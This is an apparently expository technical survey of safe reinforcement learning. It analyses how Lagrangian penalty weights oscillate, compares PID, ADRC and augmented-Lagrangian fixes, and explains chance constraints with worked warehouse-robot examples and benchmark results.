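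Even in the more careful study, costs varied a lot between runs. On one running task with a limit of 400, the average cost was 315 with a standard deviation of 191 across runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. In the route example, training with a limit of 20 instead of 25 would lower the robot's share of fast trips from 50% to 40% and its crash rate from one in 40 episodes to one in 50.

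### What an average of 25 can hide

All of these costs are averages, and very different agents can have an average cost of 25 in a 1,000-step episode:

- An agent might have exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode and never go over the limit.
- It might have 26 unsafe steps in 96% of episodes and none in the rest. The average is just under 25, but nearly every episode is over.
- It might spend one episode in 40 entirely inside hazards and have no unsafe steps in the other 39.

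In the last case, the costs have the same distribution as the robot's in the route example. Safety Gym's three scores don't distinguish these agents. Real agents probably fall in between, because some random layouts leave a clear path and others block the way with hazards.

Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on spread, but only from training. They sorted agents' costs into bands around the limit, from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe". PPO-Lagrangian had more results in both extreme bands than CPO. An agent could produce this pattern by being cautious for a while and then reckless for a while, with little variation between episodes at any one time, or by following a steady policy that has occasional very bad episodes. The chart doesn't show which happened, and the difference matters to anyone who deploys the final policy.

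Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues write that all constrained methods kept their average cost within the limit on the running tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian's average over six tasks was within the limit, at about 24, but its average cost on one of them, a simulated humanoid, was 60.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, make the same criticism of average costs and also report how often episodes go over budget and by how much. In their setting, the policy instead has fixed weights and adapts to a new task using its record of earlier episodes. While the policy is in use, a multiplier that changes after each episode makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely.

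On one running task, turning on the multiplier made the policy exceed its budget less often but by more. The share of episodes over budget fell from 21% to 18%, while the excess, averaged over all episodes, rose from 1.56 to 2.23. Dividing the excess by the share of episodes over budget gives the average size of a violation, which grew from about 7 to about 12. On another running task, the version with the multiplier had a lower average cost than an earlier method but went over budget in more episodes, 16% against 12%.

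### Optimality, the controller and estimation error

An agent's average cost could end up near the limit for three different reasons.

One explanation is that a cost near the limit is optimal. If unsafe steps earn reward, an agent that has learned the task well will take as many as the limit allows. If this explanation is right, raising the limit should raise the cost only where it also raises the return.

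Another is the rule that adjusts the multiplier. Spoor and colleagues write the standard version as

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η·(C̄_k − d)),

where C̄_k is the average episode cost in batch k of training data and η is a step size. This is a controller, like a thermostat, and d is its set point. The multiplier stops moving only when the measured cost equals d, or when λ is zero and the cost is below d.

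A little algebra shows how strongly this rule ties the cost to the limit. Suppose that λ stays above zero for K updates. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives

average of C̄_k over the K batches = d + (λ_end − λ_start)/(η·K).

If λ ends a stretch of training about where it started, the average cost over that stretch is about d, however well the agent does the task. In the route example, λ might move back and forth across 0.08. The robot would then switch between always taking the slow route (cost 0) and always taking the fast route (average cost 50). Its cost over the stretch could average 25 although no single policy had that average. Ji and colleagues update the multiplier with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step, so the equation holds only roughly for their agents.

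Spoor and colleagues report final costs averaged over the last 5% of training, so these costs come from the same batches used to update the multiplier. Part of the close match with the limit therefore follows from the arithmetic of the update rule.

Estimation error is the remaining possibility. The multiplier responds to the average cost in a batch, which may be far from the policy's true average. A batch of 20,000 steps contains only 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the robot in the route example crashes once in 40 episodes, about 60% of batches contain no crash, and the multiplier falls. About 31% contain exactly one crash, so the measured cost is 50 and the multiplier rises. No batch has a measured cost of 25, the policy's true average. These errors don't pull an agent toward the limit, but they can make its reported average cost closer to the limit than its true average, or further away.

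An experiment could separate these explanations by training agents on one task under several limits, and comparing the returns as well as the costs. Spoor and colleagues did this with two limits per task, although their aim was to compare ways of updating the multiplier. PPO-Lagrangian's results on four of the tasks were:

| Task | Limit | Average cost | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, reaching goals | 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
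| Point, reaching goals | 25 | 25.5 | 22.8 |
| Point, moving in a circle | 10 | 9.6 | 42.4 |
| Point, moving in a circle | 25 | 19.9 | 41.8 |
| One-legged runner | 25 | 24.5 | 1,683 |
| One-legged runner | 400 | 357.8 | 1,683 |
| Four-legged runner | 25 | 27.8 | 3,387 |
| Four-legged runner | 400 | 323.5 | 2,727 |

On the goal task, the higher limit more than tripled the return, which fits optimality. On the other three tasks, the cost rose with the limit but the return did not. With a limit of 400, the one-legged runner could have used the policy that had a return of 1,683 at a cost of 24.5, but it incurred about 333 more cost per episode for the same return. The controller can explain this extra cost, because it keeps lowering the penalty while the cost is below the limit, but optimality can't. The returns are noisy. The four-legged runner's return under the higher limit had a standard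 deviation of more than 1,000 across runs, so the drop in its return may be due to chance.

Researchers could make the test cleaner by freezing each final policy and running it for thousands of new episodes that play no part in updating the multiplier. That would remove the arithmetic link between the cost and the limit, reduce the estimation error, and show how the cost varies from episode to episode. They could also use a small task with known transition probabilities, where linear programming gives the best possible return at every limit. If an agent's cost reaches the limit but its return is far below the best possible, the agent is at the limit because of the controller.

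The answer matters most to a designer who sets a loose cost limit to be on the safe side, expecting the agent to use only what it needs. If agents incurred cost only when it earned them reward, a loose limit would do no harm on tasks that can be done safely. Results from the two running tasks suggest that an agent may use up a loose limit without earning extra reward.

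## Why the penalty weight oscillates during training

When the average cost over a stretch of training equals the limit, individual policies may still have been far above and far below it. Lagrangian methods tend to produce this pattern because of how they update the penalty weight. The usual rule, which the previous section introduced, can be written as

λ ← max(0, λ + K·(J − d)),

where J is the measured average cost of a batch and K, the gain, is the step size.

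Suppose λ starts at zero. Nothing discourages unsafe steps, so the cost rises along with the return and passes the limit. λ begins to grow only then, and while it is small the cost keeps rising. Eventually the penalty outweighs the extra return from unsafe steps, and the cost starts to fall. But λ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost gets back to the limit. The cost therefore drops well below the limit, λ shrinks, and after a delay the cost starts to rise again.

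### A small model of the cycle

Two equations are enough to reproduce this. Let x be the average cost of the current policy, and suppose that it rises at a rate of 1 − λ per update, while λ rises at a rate of 0.01·(x − 25). The cost stops changing when λ is 1, so 1 is the right value for the multiplier. If x starts at 25 and λ at 0, and we treat the updates as continuous, then after t updates

x = 25 + 10·sin(t/10) and λ = 1 − cos(t/10).

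| Update | Cost | Multiplier | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | The cost rises at its fastest |
| 16 | 35 | 1 | The cost starts to fall, and the multiplier keeps rising |
| 31 | 25 | 2 | The cost falls at its fastest |
| 47 | 15 | 1 | The cost starts to rise, and the multiplier keeps falling |
| 63 | 25 | 0 | The cycle repeats |

The multiplier peaks about 16 updates after the cost does, which is a quarter of a cycle. Over a full cycle the cost averages exactly 25, the limit, but half of the policies exceed it. The cost is also more than 5 away from the limit two thirds of the time, so stopping training at an arbitrary moment is unlikely to give a policy with a cost near the limit.

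In this model the swings never die out. Their size depends on the gain and on how far λ starts from its correct value. Raising the gain from 0.01 to 0.04 halves the length of the cycle and the size of the swings, which then run from 20 to 30.

### Integral control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation using control engineering. The usual rule sets the penalty weight λ to a gain times the sum of past excess costs, which makes it a form of integral control, where a control is set by the total of past errors. A heater under integral control would set its power by how cold the room had been in total since the morning, so it would still be running hard when the room reached the right temperature. In a Safety Gym run with the usual rule, they found that the cost and λ oscillated a quarter-cycle apart,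 which they call characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

They build on work from the 1980s by John Platt and Alan Barr, who showed that this kind of update makes the system behave like an oscillating spring. When the policy has a single adjustable number x, which is also its average cost, the equation is

x″ + A·x′ + K·(x − d) = 0,

where x′ is the speed at which the cost changes and x″ its acceleration. A is the friction. It comes from the curvature of the return and the cost. If each additional unit of cost earns less return than the last, A is positive and the swings die out. In the small model every unit earns the same, so A is zero. The route example has no curvature either, since its average reward, 10 + 4p, and its average cost, 50p, are both straight lines.

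Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing the rule for λ. Their version is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative, and sets λ to the sum of three terms, or to zero if the sum is negative:

- K_I times the accumulated excess cost, as before
- K_P times the excess cost right now
- K_D times the latest increase in cost, if there was one

Setting K_P to 0.1 in the small model makes A equal to 0.1. The cost then peaks at 30.5 instead of 35, dips to about 24.1, and after that stays very close to the limit. The total excess, summed over all updates above the limit, is about 120 however long training lasts. Without the proportional term, this total grows by 200 in every cycle.

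The proportional term can't remove the first overshoot. When the cost has settled at the limit, the current excess is zero, so the accumulated excess alone must hold λ at 1. With K_I = 0.01, that takes a net total excess of 100, whatever the value of K_P. Starting λ close to its right value avoids this, but the designer rarely knows that value.

The derivative term slows the rise in cost. With K_D = 1, the cost in the model initially rises half as fast, because an increase of 0.5 per update adds 0.5 to the penalty.

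### PID control in Safety Gym

With the ordinary update rule, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. They also trained agents in DoggoButton1, one of the harder environments, where a four-legged robot presses buttons. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillation at each of the cost limits they tested (50, 100, 150 and 200) without much loss of return.

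"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" also varied the integral gain K_I over several orders of magnitude on DoggoGoal2, where a robot walks to goals among many hazards, with the cost limit set at 50. As in the small model, higher gains made the swings smaller and faster until they disappeared, but the return also fell. The paper examined why on DoggoButton1, using a gain of 0.1. The measured cost is noisy, and with such a high gain the penalty jumped between its extremes over the first 500 updates, so the agent often had little chance to learn about reward. With a gain of 0.001 and a proportional term, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the return stayed high.

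Settings were compared by their total excess cost, summed over all training updates, with updates below the limit counted as zero. On all four tasks tested, adding a proportional term reduced this total when the integral gain was below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated and the proportional term made little difference. On DoggoGoal2, agents with a proportional term achieved a combination of high returns and low total excess that no agent trained with the integral term alone matched. Each result is an average of only four runs.

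When the cost limit was raised from 10 to 35 partway through training on a simple navigation task, the cost rose more gradually with the derivative term than without it. This could make it easier to watch a system for trouble as its limit is relaxed.

All these gains depend on the units of the reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the best policy stays the same but the right multiplier is ten times larger, so the old gains are too small. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's influence on each policy update to match the reward's. With this change, training curves were nearly identical for rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10.

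Adding friction had the effect the theory predicts, which supports their diagnosis. However, they chose the gains by hand and left a more rigorous analysis to later work.

### Cycling between tied policies

The small model assumes that the policy changes gradually. An agent that finds the best policy for each value of λ can oscillate for a different reason, and friction doesn't remove that cause.

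In the route example, the two routes tie at λ = 0.08. Suppose the robot always uses the best policy for the current λ, and each update adds 0.001 times the average cost minus the limit to λ. Starting from zero, λ rises to 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and then 0.1 while the robot always takes the fast route. At 0.1 the slow route is better, so the robot switches, the average cost drops to 0 and λ falls back to 0.075. The robot then alternates between always fast and always slow. Its averages over these updates match those of the half-and-half mixture, but it never uses that policy.

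A smaller step size would only reduce the size of λ's oscillations around 0.08. Once λ was near 0.08, the robot would still switch between the same two policies at every update.

Benchmark tasks can come close to a tie. For each of eight tasks, Spoor and colleagues plotted return against cost for agents trained with fixed weights. The slope of this curve at any point is the weight that should lead an agent there. When the Point robot had to press buttons, the curve was roughly straight. One weight then suits many different costs about equally well, so a small change in λ can move the agent a long way along the curve. When Point had to move in a circle, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond it, so a wide range of weights should lead to a cost near 20.

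The best weight for a given limit varied a lot between tasks, and results for the same weight varied a lot between runs. For the one-legged runner, return rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. The curve of best possible returns is concave, so the agents were probably not optimal, although noise or the smoothing of the curves could also explain the shape.

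Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that methods that only update multipliers don't, in general, converge to an optimal policy. If the agent always uses the best policy for the current multiplier λ, and λ keeps updating, the long-run average cost of each run satisfies the limit with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most η·B²/2, where η is the step size for λ and B is the most by which one step's cost can differ from the limit. These guarantees apply to the whole sequence of actions, so the policy at any single point in training may not be close to optimal.

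Their solution is to keep updating λ after training. The policy takes λ as an input, and the agent trains over a range of values so that it has a good policy for each. Once deployed, the agent updates λ at regular intervals according to the costs it has just incurred. This handles the monitoring problem because neglecting one region raises the weight on visiting it until the agent goes there.

Updating the penalty weight λ after every trip leads to odd behavior when costs are rare and large. Suppose the warehouse robot uses a step size of 0.001. A collision exceeds the limit by 975 and adds 0.975 to λ, while a trip without a collision subtracts 0.025. After each collision, the robot uses the slow route for 36 to 39 trips, then takes the fast route every time until it crashes again. It is most careful just after a crash, even though the aisle is no more dangerous than before.

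The guarantee is also weak here. B is 975, so with a step size of 0.001 the bound allows a shortfall of about 475 units of reward, although a trip earns at most 14 and the actual shortfall would be about 0.6. A step size of one millionth brings the guaranteed shortfall below 0.5, but λ then needs about 3,200 fast trips to climb from 0 to 0.08. The robot would crash about 160 times on those trips, twice as often as the limit allows.

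### Guarantees for the average policy and the last one

Many theoretical results on Lagrangian methods also concern averages over training. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. Weak regret adds the signed difference between each policy's average cost and the limit, so a cautious policy can offset a dangerous one. Strong regret adds only the amounts by which policies exceed the limit. The paper uses the same two measures for lost reward.

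In the small model, the weak regret for cost returns to zero after every cycle, while the strong regret grows by 200. Stooke and colleagues used strong regret for cost to compare their controllers.

Theorists usually try to prove that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of episodes and the regret per episode shrinks toward zero. Sublinear weak regret is little evidence of safety during training. A method that alternates between a policy 10 above the cost limit and one 10 below it has no weak regret for cost after any even number of episodes, although it breaks the limit in half of them. This is called error cancellation, and Müller and colleagues credit *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) with pointing it out. They add that the methods really do oscillate, so the problem isn't a flaw in the proofs.

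Sublinear weak regret does lead to a policy that is safe on average. A designer can save every policy from training and pick one at random at the start of each episode, and this mixture approaches the optimal average reward and cost. For the warehouse robot, the mixture chooses always fast or always slow with equal probability, which is optimal. But few people would want to store thousands of neural networks for this. And if a company picks one saved policy for each robot and keeps it, half of its robots cross the forklift aisle on every trip and crash once in 20 trips.

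Müller and colleagues give the first efficient primal-dual method with sublinear strong regret in an unknown environment. Their method adds two terms to the Lagrangian, each with a small weight τ. One rewards the policy for randomness, and the other keeps λ from growing too large. These terms make the best policy unique for every λ, and the policies converge to one solution instead of circling around it.

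In the route example with τ = 1, the robot's best response to λ = 0.10 is to take the fast route 27% of the time instead of never, and its best response to λ = 0.05 is to take it 82% of the time instead of always. The process can then settle, at a fast-route share of about 50.2% and an average cost of 25.08. The extra terms cause the small excess over the limit, and a smaller τ reduces it.

The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length, and the experiments use simple environments. In those experiments, only the new method achieved sublinear strong regret. Strong regret still concerns each policy's average cost, so a sequence of policies that each crash once in 40 episodes would have no regret for cost.

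### Newer controllers and penalties

It isn't clear that PID control helps outside the experiments of Stooke and colleagues. Spoor and colleagues also tested it on their 16 combinations of task and limit. PID control had a higher return than the ordinary rule in 11 of them, but its average cost exceeded the limit in seven, compared with four for the ordinary rule. When Point had to reach goals under a limit of 10, PID control ended at a cost of 27.5, while the ordinary rule stayed within the limit. They conclude that the better method depends on both the task and the limit.

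However, they tried only one PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. With K_P at 0.0001, a policy that exceeds its limit by 25 adds only 0.0025 to the multiplier through the proportional term, which gives very little damping. The comparison is good evidence that PID control needs tuning, but it gives little reason to think a tuned controller would fail.

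*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) to reduce the need for tuning. ADRC treats everything that changes the cost unpredictably, such as noise and changes in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent costs and adjusts λ to cancel it. The method also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly down to d, so an agent that starts out unsafe may exceed the limit for a while. PID control and the ordinary rule are special cases of this method.

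ADRC reportedly reduced the rate of violations during training by up to 74%. In the main comparison, which covered four base algorithms on two tasks, the reduction relative to the ordinary rule ranged from 4% to 50%. Violation rates with ADRC were still 29% to 71%, compared with 45% to 73% for PID control.

ADRC has a lower violation rate than PID control partly because it keeps the average cost lower. When a car had to push a box, ADRC with TRPO had a violation rate of 29% and an average cost of 20.5 during training, compared with 45% and 25.8 for PID control. If a controller keeps the cost centered on the limit, roughly half of the measured costs will be above it, so a much lower violation rate requires a lower average. A stricter limit would have a similar effect with any controller.

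ADRC also has settings of its own, and it benefits from tuning them. On a race-car task, changing one setting from 1 to 0.01 reduced the violation rate from 70% to 20%. Zhang and colleagues stress that even 70% was better than PID control's 79%.

Another group of remedies changes the penalty instead of the controller. An augmented Lagrangian adds a term that grows with the square of the excess cost. The effective penalty is then λ + ρ·(J − d), where ρ is the weight on the new term, so it changes as soon as the cost does. In the small model, ρ = 0.1 gives exactly the same path as the proportional term with K_P = 0.1.

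The squared term also breaks the tie in the route example. With λ = 0.08 and ρ = 0.001, the half-and-half mixture is worth 12, and either route on its own is worth about 11.7. This works only if the squared term applies to the policy's average cost and not to the reward for individual actions.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a stricter kind of constraint, which limits the future cost from every state separately. Each state needs its own multiplier, which a neural network supplies. Sharing one network makes oscillation worse, because an update meant for one state also changes the multipliers of similar states. The method adds the squared term and trains the network toward a calculated target value for each multiplier. On eight tasks, with five runs each, it trained more steadily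 and balanced return and cost better than the alternatives. PID control and a simpler augmented Lagrangian method also reduced the oscillations in these tests, but often lowered return.

They also prove that the multipliers converge, but only if the return is concave in the policy and the cost is convex. The two-door task from an earlier section breaks this assumption because its return, p², is not concave. They write that PID control often does no better than the ordinary rule in practice, citing an earlier study by Spoor and colleagues. In the 2026 version of that study, the evidence comes from a single PID setting.

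Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, apply an augmented Lagrangian to diffusion policies, which produce an action by refining random noise in steps. Such a policy can choose between two aisles without putting most of its probability on the shelf between them, as a Gaussian policy might. But the refinement follows the slope of the Lagrangian, which tends to be very uneven early in training, and errors in λ distort it further. The augmented Lagrangian's squared term makes the slope smoother near the limit. Cheng and colleagues report competitive returns with fewer violations than earlier methods. They also prove that the squared term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the proof assumes that λ has its optimal value, so it doesn't cover the policies an agent uses while λ is still changing.

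## Limits on the probability of a violation

A chance constraint limits how often episodes go over the cost limit and puts no limit on the size of the excess:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

With d = 25 and δ = 5%, at most one episode in 20 may cost more than 25. A limit on value-at-risk (VaR) expresses the same requirement in units of cost. VaR is the cost that only a fraction δ of episodes exceed, so it is at most d exactly when the chance constraint holds. For this reason, *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses "chance constraint" as another name for a limit on VaR.

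Chance constraints come from the oil business. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain. A refiner can't reasonably stock enough for every possible winter, but it can plan to meet demand with a stated probability. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, made this a general method for sequences of decisions. The method first finds the best probability distributions for the outcomes, then looks for decision rules of a chosen form whose outcomes come closest to them. According to *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022), a reservoir operation problem was the first use of chance constraints in dynamic programming, which solves a sequential problem by working backward from its last step.

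### Three events with one name

Researchers apply the term to limits on three different events:

- The total cost of the episode exceeds d. Chow and colleagues use this version.
- The agent enters an unsafe state at any time in the episode. Engineers call this a joint or mission-wide constraint.
- The agent is in an unsafe state at one particular step. The limit then applies to every step separately, as an individual constraint.

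The warehouse robot that always scrapes along a shelf for 25 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, never exceeds a limit of 25 on its total cost. But it enters an unsafe state in every episode, so it violates any limit below 1 on the probability of ever being unsafe.

A small probability per step can also build up to a large one per episode. If each step of a 1,000-step episode independently has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the whole episode is safe with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so about 63% of episodes contain at least one unsafe step. To keep that share at 5%, the risk per step has to be about 0.005%.

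Unsafe steps are rarely independent, since a robot that has driven into a hazard usually needs several steps to get out. The same 0.1% per step is compatible with very different risks per episode:

| How unsafe steps occur | Episodes with at least one |
|---|---|
| One episode in 1,000 is unsafe throughout | 0.1% |
| In runs of ten steps | about 10% |
| Independently | 63% |
| Exactly one per episode, at a random time | 100% |

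Episodes average one unsafe step in all four cases, so a limit on that average doesn't distinguish between them either.

A limit on the probability of ever being unsafe also needs a stated time horizon. In *EigenSafe*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability of staying safe for t + 1 steps by averaging the probabilities of staying safe for t steps from each possible next state. Under fairly general conditions, this probability eventually shrinks by the same factor with each added step, wherever the agent started. With a factor of 0.999, it halves about every 690 steps. Over an infinite horizon, the probability therefore falls to zero for nearly every policy, so it can't be used to compare them. Jang and colleagues compare the factors instead, and a factor closer to 1 means a safer policy.

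### Why chance constraints are hard to optimize

The indicator of a violation is 1 if an episode violates the limit and 0 otherwise, so it is flat everywhere except for a jump at the limit. Under a limit of 25, for example, reducing an episode's cost from 40 to 30 or from 24 to 10 leaves the indicator unchanged. A training method that follows the indicator's slope therefore gets no direction from it. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this lack of a usable gradient may explain why researchers usually limit average costs instead.

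Memory is another difficulty. Suppose a robot makes two trips per episode, and on each it can take a shortcut that adds a cost of exactly 20. Under a limit of 25, one shortcut is acceptable and two are a violation. Consider three robots:

- One picks a trip at random and takes the shortcut only on that trip. It never exceeds the limit.
- Another tosses a coin before each trip. It takes both shortcuts, and so exceeds the limit, in 25% of episodes.
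- The last tosses one coin at the start and takes both shortcuts or neither. It exceeds the limit in 50% of episodes.

Each robot takes the shortcut on half of its first trips and half of its second trips, so they all have the same occupancy measure, average reward and average cost, which is 20. The linear program from the section on average costs works only with occupancy measures, so it can't enforce a limit on the violation probability here. The first robot does best because its choice on the second trip depends on the cost it has already incurred.

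The same example shows that the set of allowed policies can be non-convex, so a policy halfway between two allowed policies may not be allowed. Suppose a memoryless robot takes the shortcut with probability p₁ on the first trip and p₂ on the second, so it violates the limit with probability p₁·p₂. Always taking the shortcut on the first trip and never on the second is safe, and so is the reverse. Halfway between these two policies, both probabilities are one half and the violation probability is 25%. A method that improves the policy in small steps may settle on taking the shortcut on the first trip even if the shortcut earns more on the second. The proof that the duality gap is zero also relied on averaging policies, so it doesn't carry over to memoryless policies under a chance constraint.

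Chow and colleagues avoid this problem with the conversion described at the end of the section on average costs. They add the remaining budget to the state and a cost at the end of any episode that breaks the limit, which turns the problem back into a CMDP with a limit on an average. This requires a larger state. When every unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 25, a counter with 27 values is enough (0 to 25, and "over"). If costs can take any value, the policy also has to handle a continuous quantity.

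### Counting unsafe steps and allocating risk

A limit on the probability of ever being unsafe is easier to convert into an expected-cost constraint. The designer assigns a cost of 1 to the first unsafe step of an episode and 0 to every other step, so the expected total cost equals the probability that the episode is unsafe. The state needs only one additional flag, which records whether an unsafe step has already occurred.

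Ono, Pavone and colleagues, in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, point out that earlier constrained dynamic programming could handle only limits on averages of summed per-step costs, and that joint chance constraints do not have this additive form. In work for NASA summarized in Tech Briefs, Masahiro Ono and Yoshiaki Kuwata rewrite the joint constraint as a limit on the average of a sum of indicators, add it to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, and solve the result by ordinary dynamic programming. By contrast, according to the summary, putting an arbitrary penalty on failure states can't explicitly bound the probability of failure. This is the same objection to fixed penalty weights as in the first section.

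A cruder method drops the flag and assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe step. An unsafe episode has at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per episode is at least as large as the probability of an unsafe episode. Limiting that average to 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. But if unsafe episodes have ten unsafe steps on average, this limit allows only 0.5% of episodes to be unsafe, a tenth of what the designer intended to allow.

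Chen and colleagues bound how much return this strictness loses. Over 1,000 steps with δ = 5%, they compare a strict limit, an average of 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, with a loose one, an average of 50. Every policy that meets the strict limit meets the chance constraint, and every policy that meets the chance constraint meets the loose limit, because at most 5% of episodes then contain unsafe steps and each contains at most 1,000. The best return under the chance constraint therefore lies between the best returns under the two average limits. The Lagrange multiplier of the strict problem is the rate at which the best return rises as the strict limit is loosened, so the strict limit loses at most that rate times the difference between the limits. If allowing one more percentage point of unsafe steps at the strict limit adds 2 units of return, the loss is at most about 10, since the limits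 are about 5 percentage points apart. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any memoryless policy, and in one of their experiments Chen and colleagues found that the bound could be much too high.

Control engineers usually derive the strict limit from Boole's inequality instead, which states that the probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the probabilities of each violation. That sum is also the average number of unsafe steps, so the two bounds are the same. A designer can therefore replace one joint constraint with 1,000 individual constraints whose risk limits add up to at most δ.

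The simplest way is to divide the 5% equally, at 0.005% per step. But suppose the robot spends ten of its 1,000 steps crossing a forklift aisle and the rest on an empty floor where nothing can go wrong. An equal split allows a total risk of only 0.05% in the aisle and leaves the other 4.95% unused. If the designer assigns the full 5% to the ten aisle steps, each may carry a risk of 0.5%, a hundred times as much. This is called risk allocation, and *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares it to sharing out a scarce resource. The paper credits the idea to 2008 work by Ono and Brian Williams, and the underlying mathematics to András Prékopa.

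The sum overstates the risk more when unsafe steps cluster together. If unsafe steps are independent, a 0.005% chance per step gives a 4.9% chance per episode, so the bound is nearly exact. If they come in runs of ten, about nine tenths of the permitted risk goes unused. Engineers accept this because the individual constraints often have exact formulas. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the bound for this reason, in a controller that replans as it runs.

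If a controller replans as it runs, and each plan covers only the next 20 steps with its own 5% limit on the probability of a violation, the probability of a violation over the whole run can be far above 5%. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* reports finding no controller of this kind that rigorously guarantees a limit for the whole run.

### Learning from violations

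Chow and colleagues train directly on violations, without a model of the environment. Their basic method repeats three steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record which ones reach the cost limit.
2. Update the policy to do better on the task, and also make the actions taken in violating episodes less likely, with weight λ.
3. Raise λ if the share of violating episodes is above δ, and lower it if the share is below δ.

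The second step avoids the flat indicator because the method never differentiates it. The update follows the formula

slope of P(violation) = E[ 1{violation} · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ],

in which the indicator is only a weight of 0 or 1 for each episode. The derivative applies to the policy's probability of choosing the actions that produced the episode, and that probability changes smoothly. Chow and colleagues prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change improves.

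They tested it on a buyer who has to purchase a good within 20 steps while its price keeps doubling or halving at random. At most 5% of runs were to cost 3 or more. They trained agents with the basic method and with an actor-critic method, which also learns to predict future costs and gives the policy the remaining budget. They then ran each finished policy 10,000 times:

| Method | Chance constraint | Average cost | VaR (5%) | Average of the worst 5% |
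|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Basic | yes | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
| Actor-critic | no | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic | yes | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |

Both constrained policies met the limit, at average costs 60% to 70% higher than without it. The basic method also greatly reduced the cost of the worst runs. With the actor-critic method, the cost exceeded in 5% of runs fell from 3.220 to 2.300, but the average cost of those runs rose from 3.331 to 4.006. The constraint does not penalize this increase, although the results come from one trained policy per method, so chance in training may account for some of it.

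Chen and colleagues derive a similar formula for staying safe throughout an episode. The basic version uses only episodes that were safe at every step in the safety part of the update. An agent that becomes unsafe at step 900 therefore learns nothing about safety from the 899 safe steps before it, and a policy that is usually unsafe gets very little signal. Their improved version weights each action by the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, provided that the episode has been safe so far. This makes the updates less noisy but requires a good estimate of that probability. In a navigation test, they calculated it from the distance to the nearest obstacle, using a formula with two learned parameters, but such a convenient measure won't exist for every task.

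They compared the methods on a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout the landing, with a target of 95% safe landings. Each method had ten training runs, and each trained policy made 200 test landings:

| Training | Safe landings |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Limit on the average cost | 89.0% |
| Probability constraint, plain version | 93.3% |
| Probability constraint, improved version | 95.3% |

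Only the improved version reached the target, and its return was close to that of the unconstrained agent. The result for the agent with a limit on its average cost is harder to interpret. If that agent had met the strict limit described above, at least 95% of its landings would have been safe. Either it had a looser limit or it missed the strict one, so the comparison may reflect the setup more than the difference between the two kinds of constraint.

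The same caution applies to Chen and colleagues' Safety Gym results. When the Car robot had to reach goals, the probability constraint gave a return of 14.6 and a safety score of 99.1%, compared with 7.9 and 89.4% for a Lagrangian method with a limit on the average. They tested ten policies five times each. If each test was one episode, the share of fully safe episodes could only be a multiple of 2%, so 99.1% is probably the share of safe steps. In 1,000-step episodes, that would mean an average of about nine unsafe steps per episode, and every episode could include some.

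Jang and colleagues train a network to estimate the long-run factor by which the probability of staying safe shrinks, together with the relative safety of each state and action. They use these estimates to constrain policy updates. On standard simulated tasks, their agents had about the same reward and safety as recent alternatives. They also used the estimates to reject candidate actions that were not safe enough on a real robot arm that prepares food.

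### The route example with a limit on violations

In the route example, an episode costs more than 25 only if the robot crashes. A robot that takes the fast route with probability p crashes with probability 0.05p, so a chance constraint with δ = 5% allows p = 1. The robot takes the fast route every time and earns 14. Its average cost is 50, twice what the expected-cost constraint permits. An unconstrained robot would do the same, so the Lagrange multiplier is zero.

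The cost of a crash doesn't affect the chance constraint as long as it is above 25. If a crash cost 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the fast route's average cost would rise to 50,000, but the chance constraint would still permit the route in every episode. An expected-cost limit of 25 would permit it in only one episode in 2,000.

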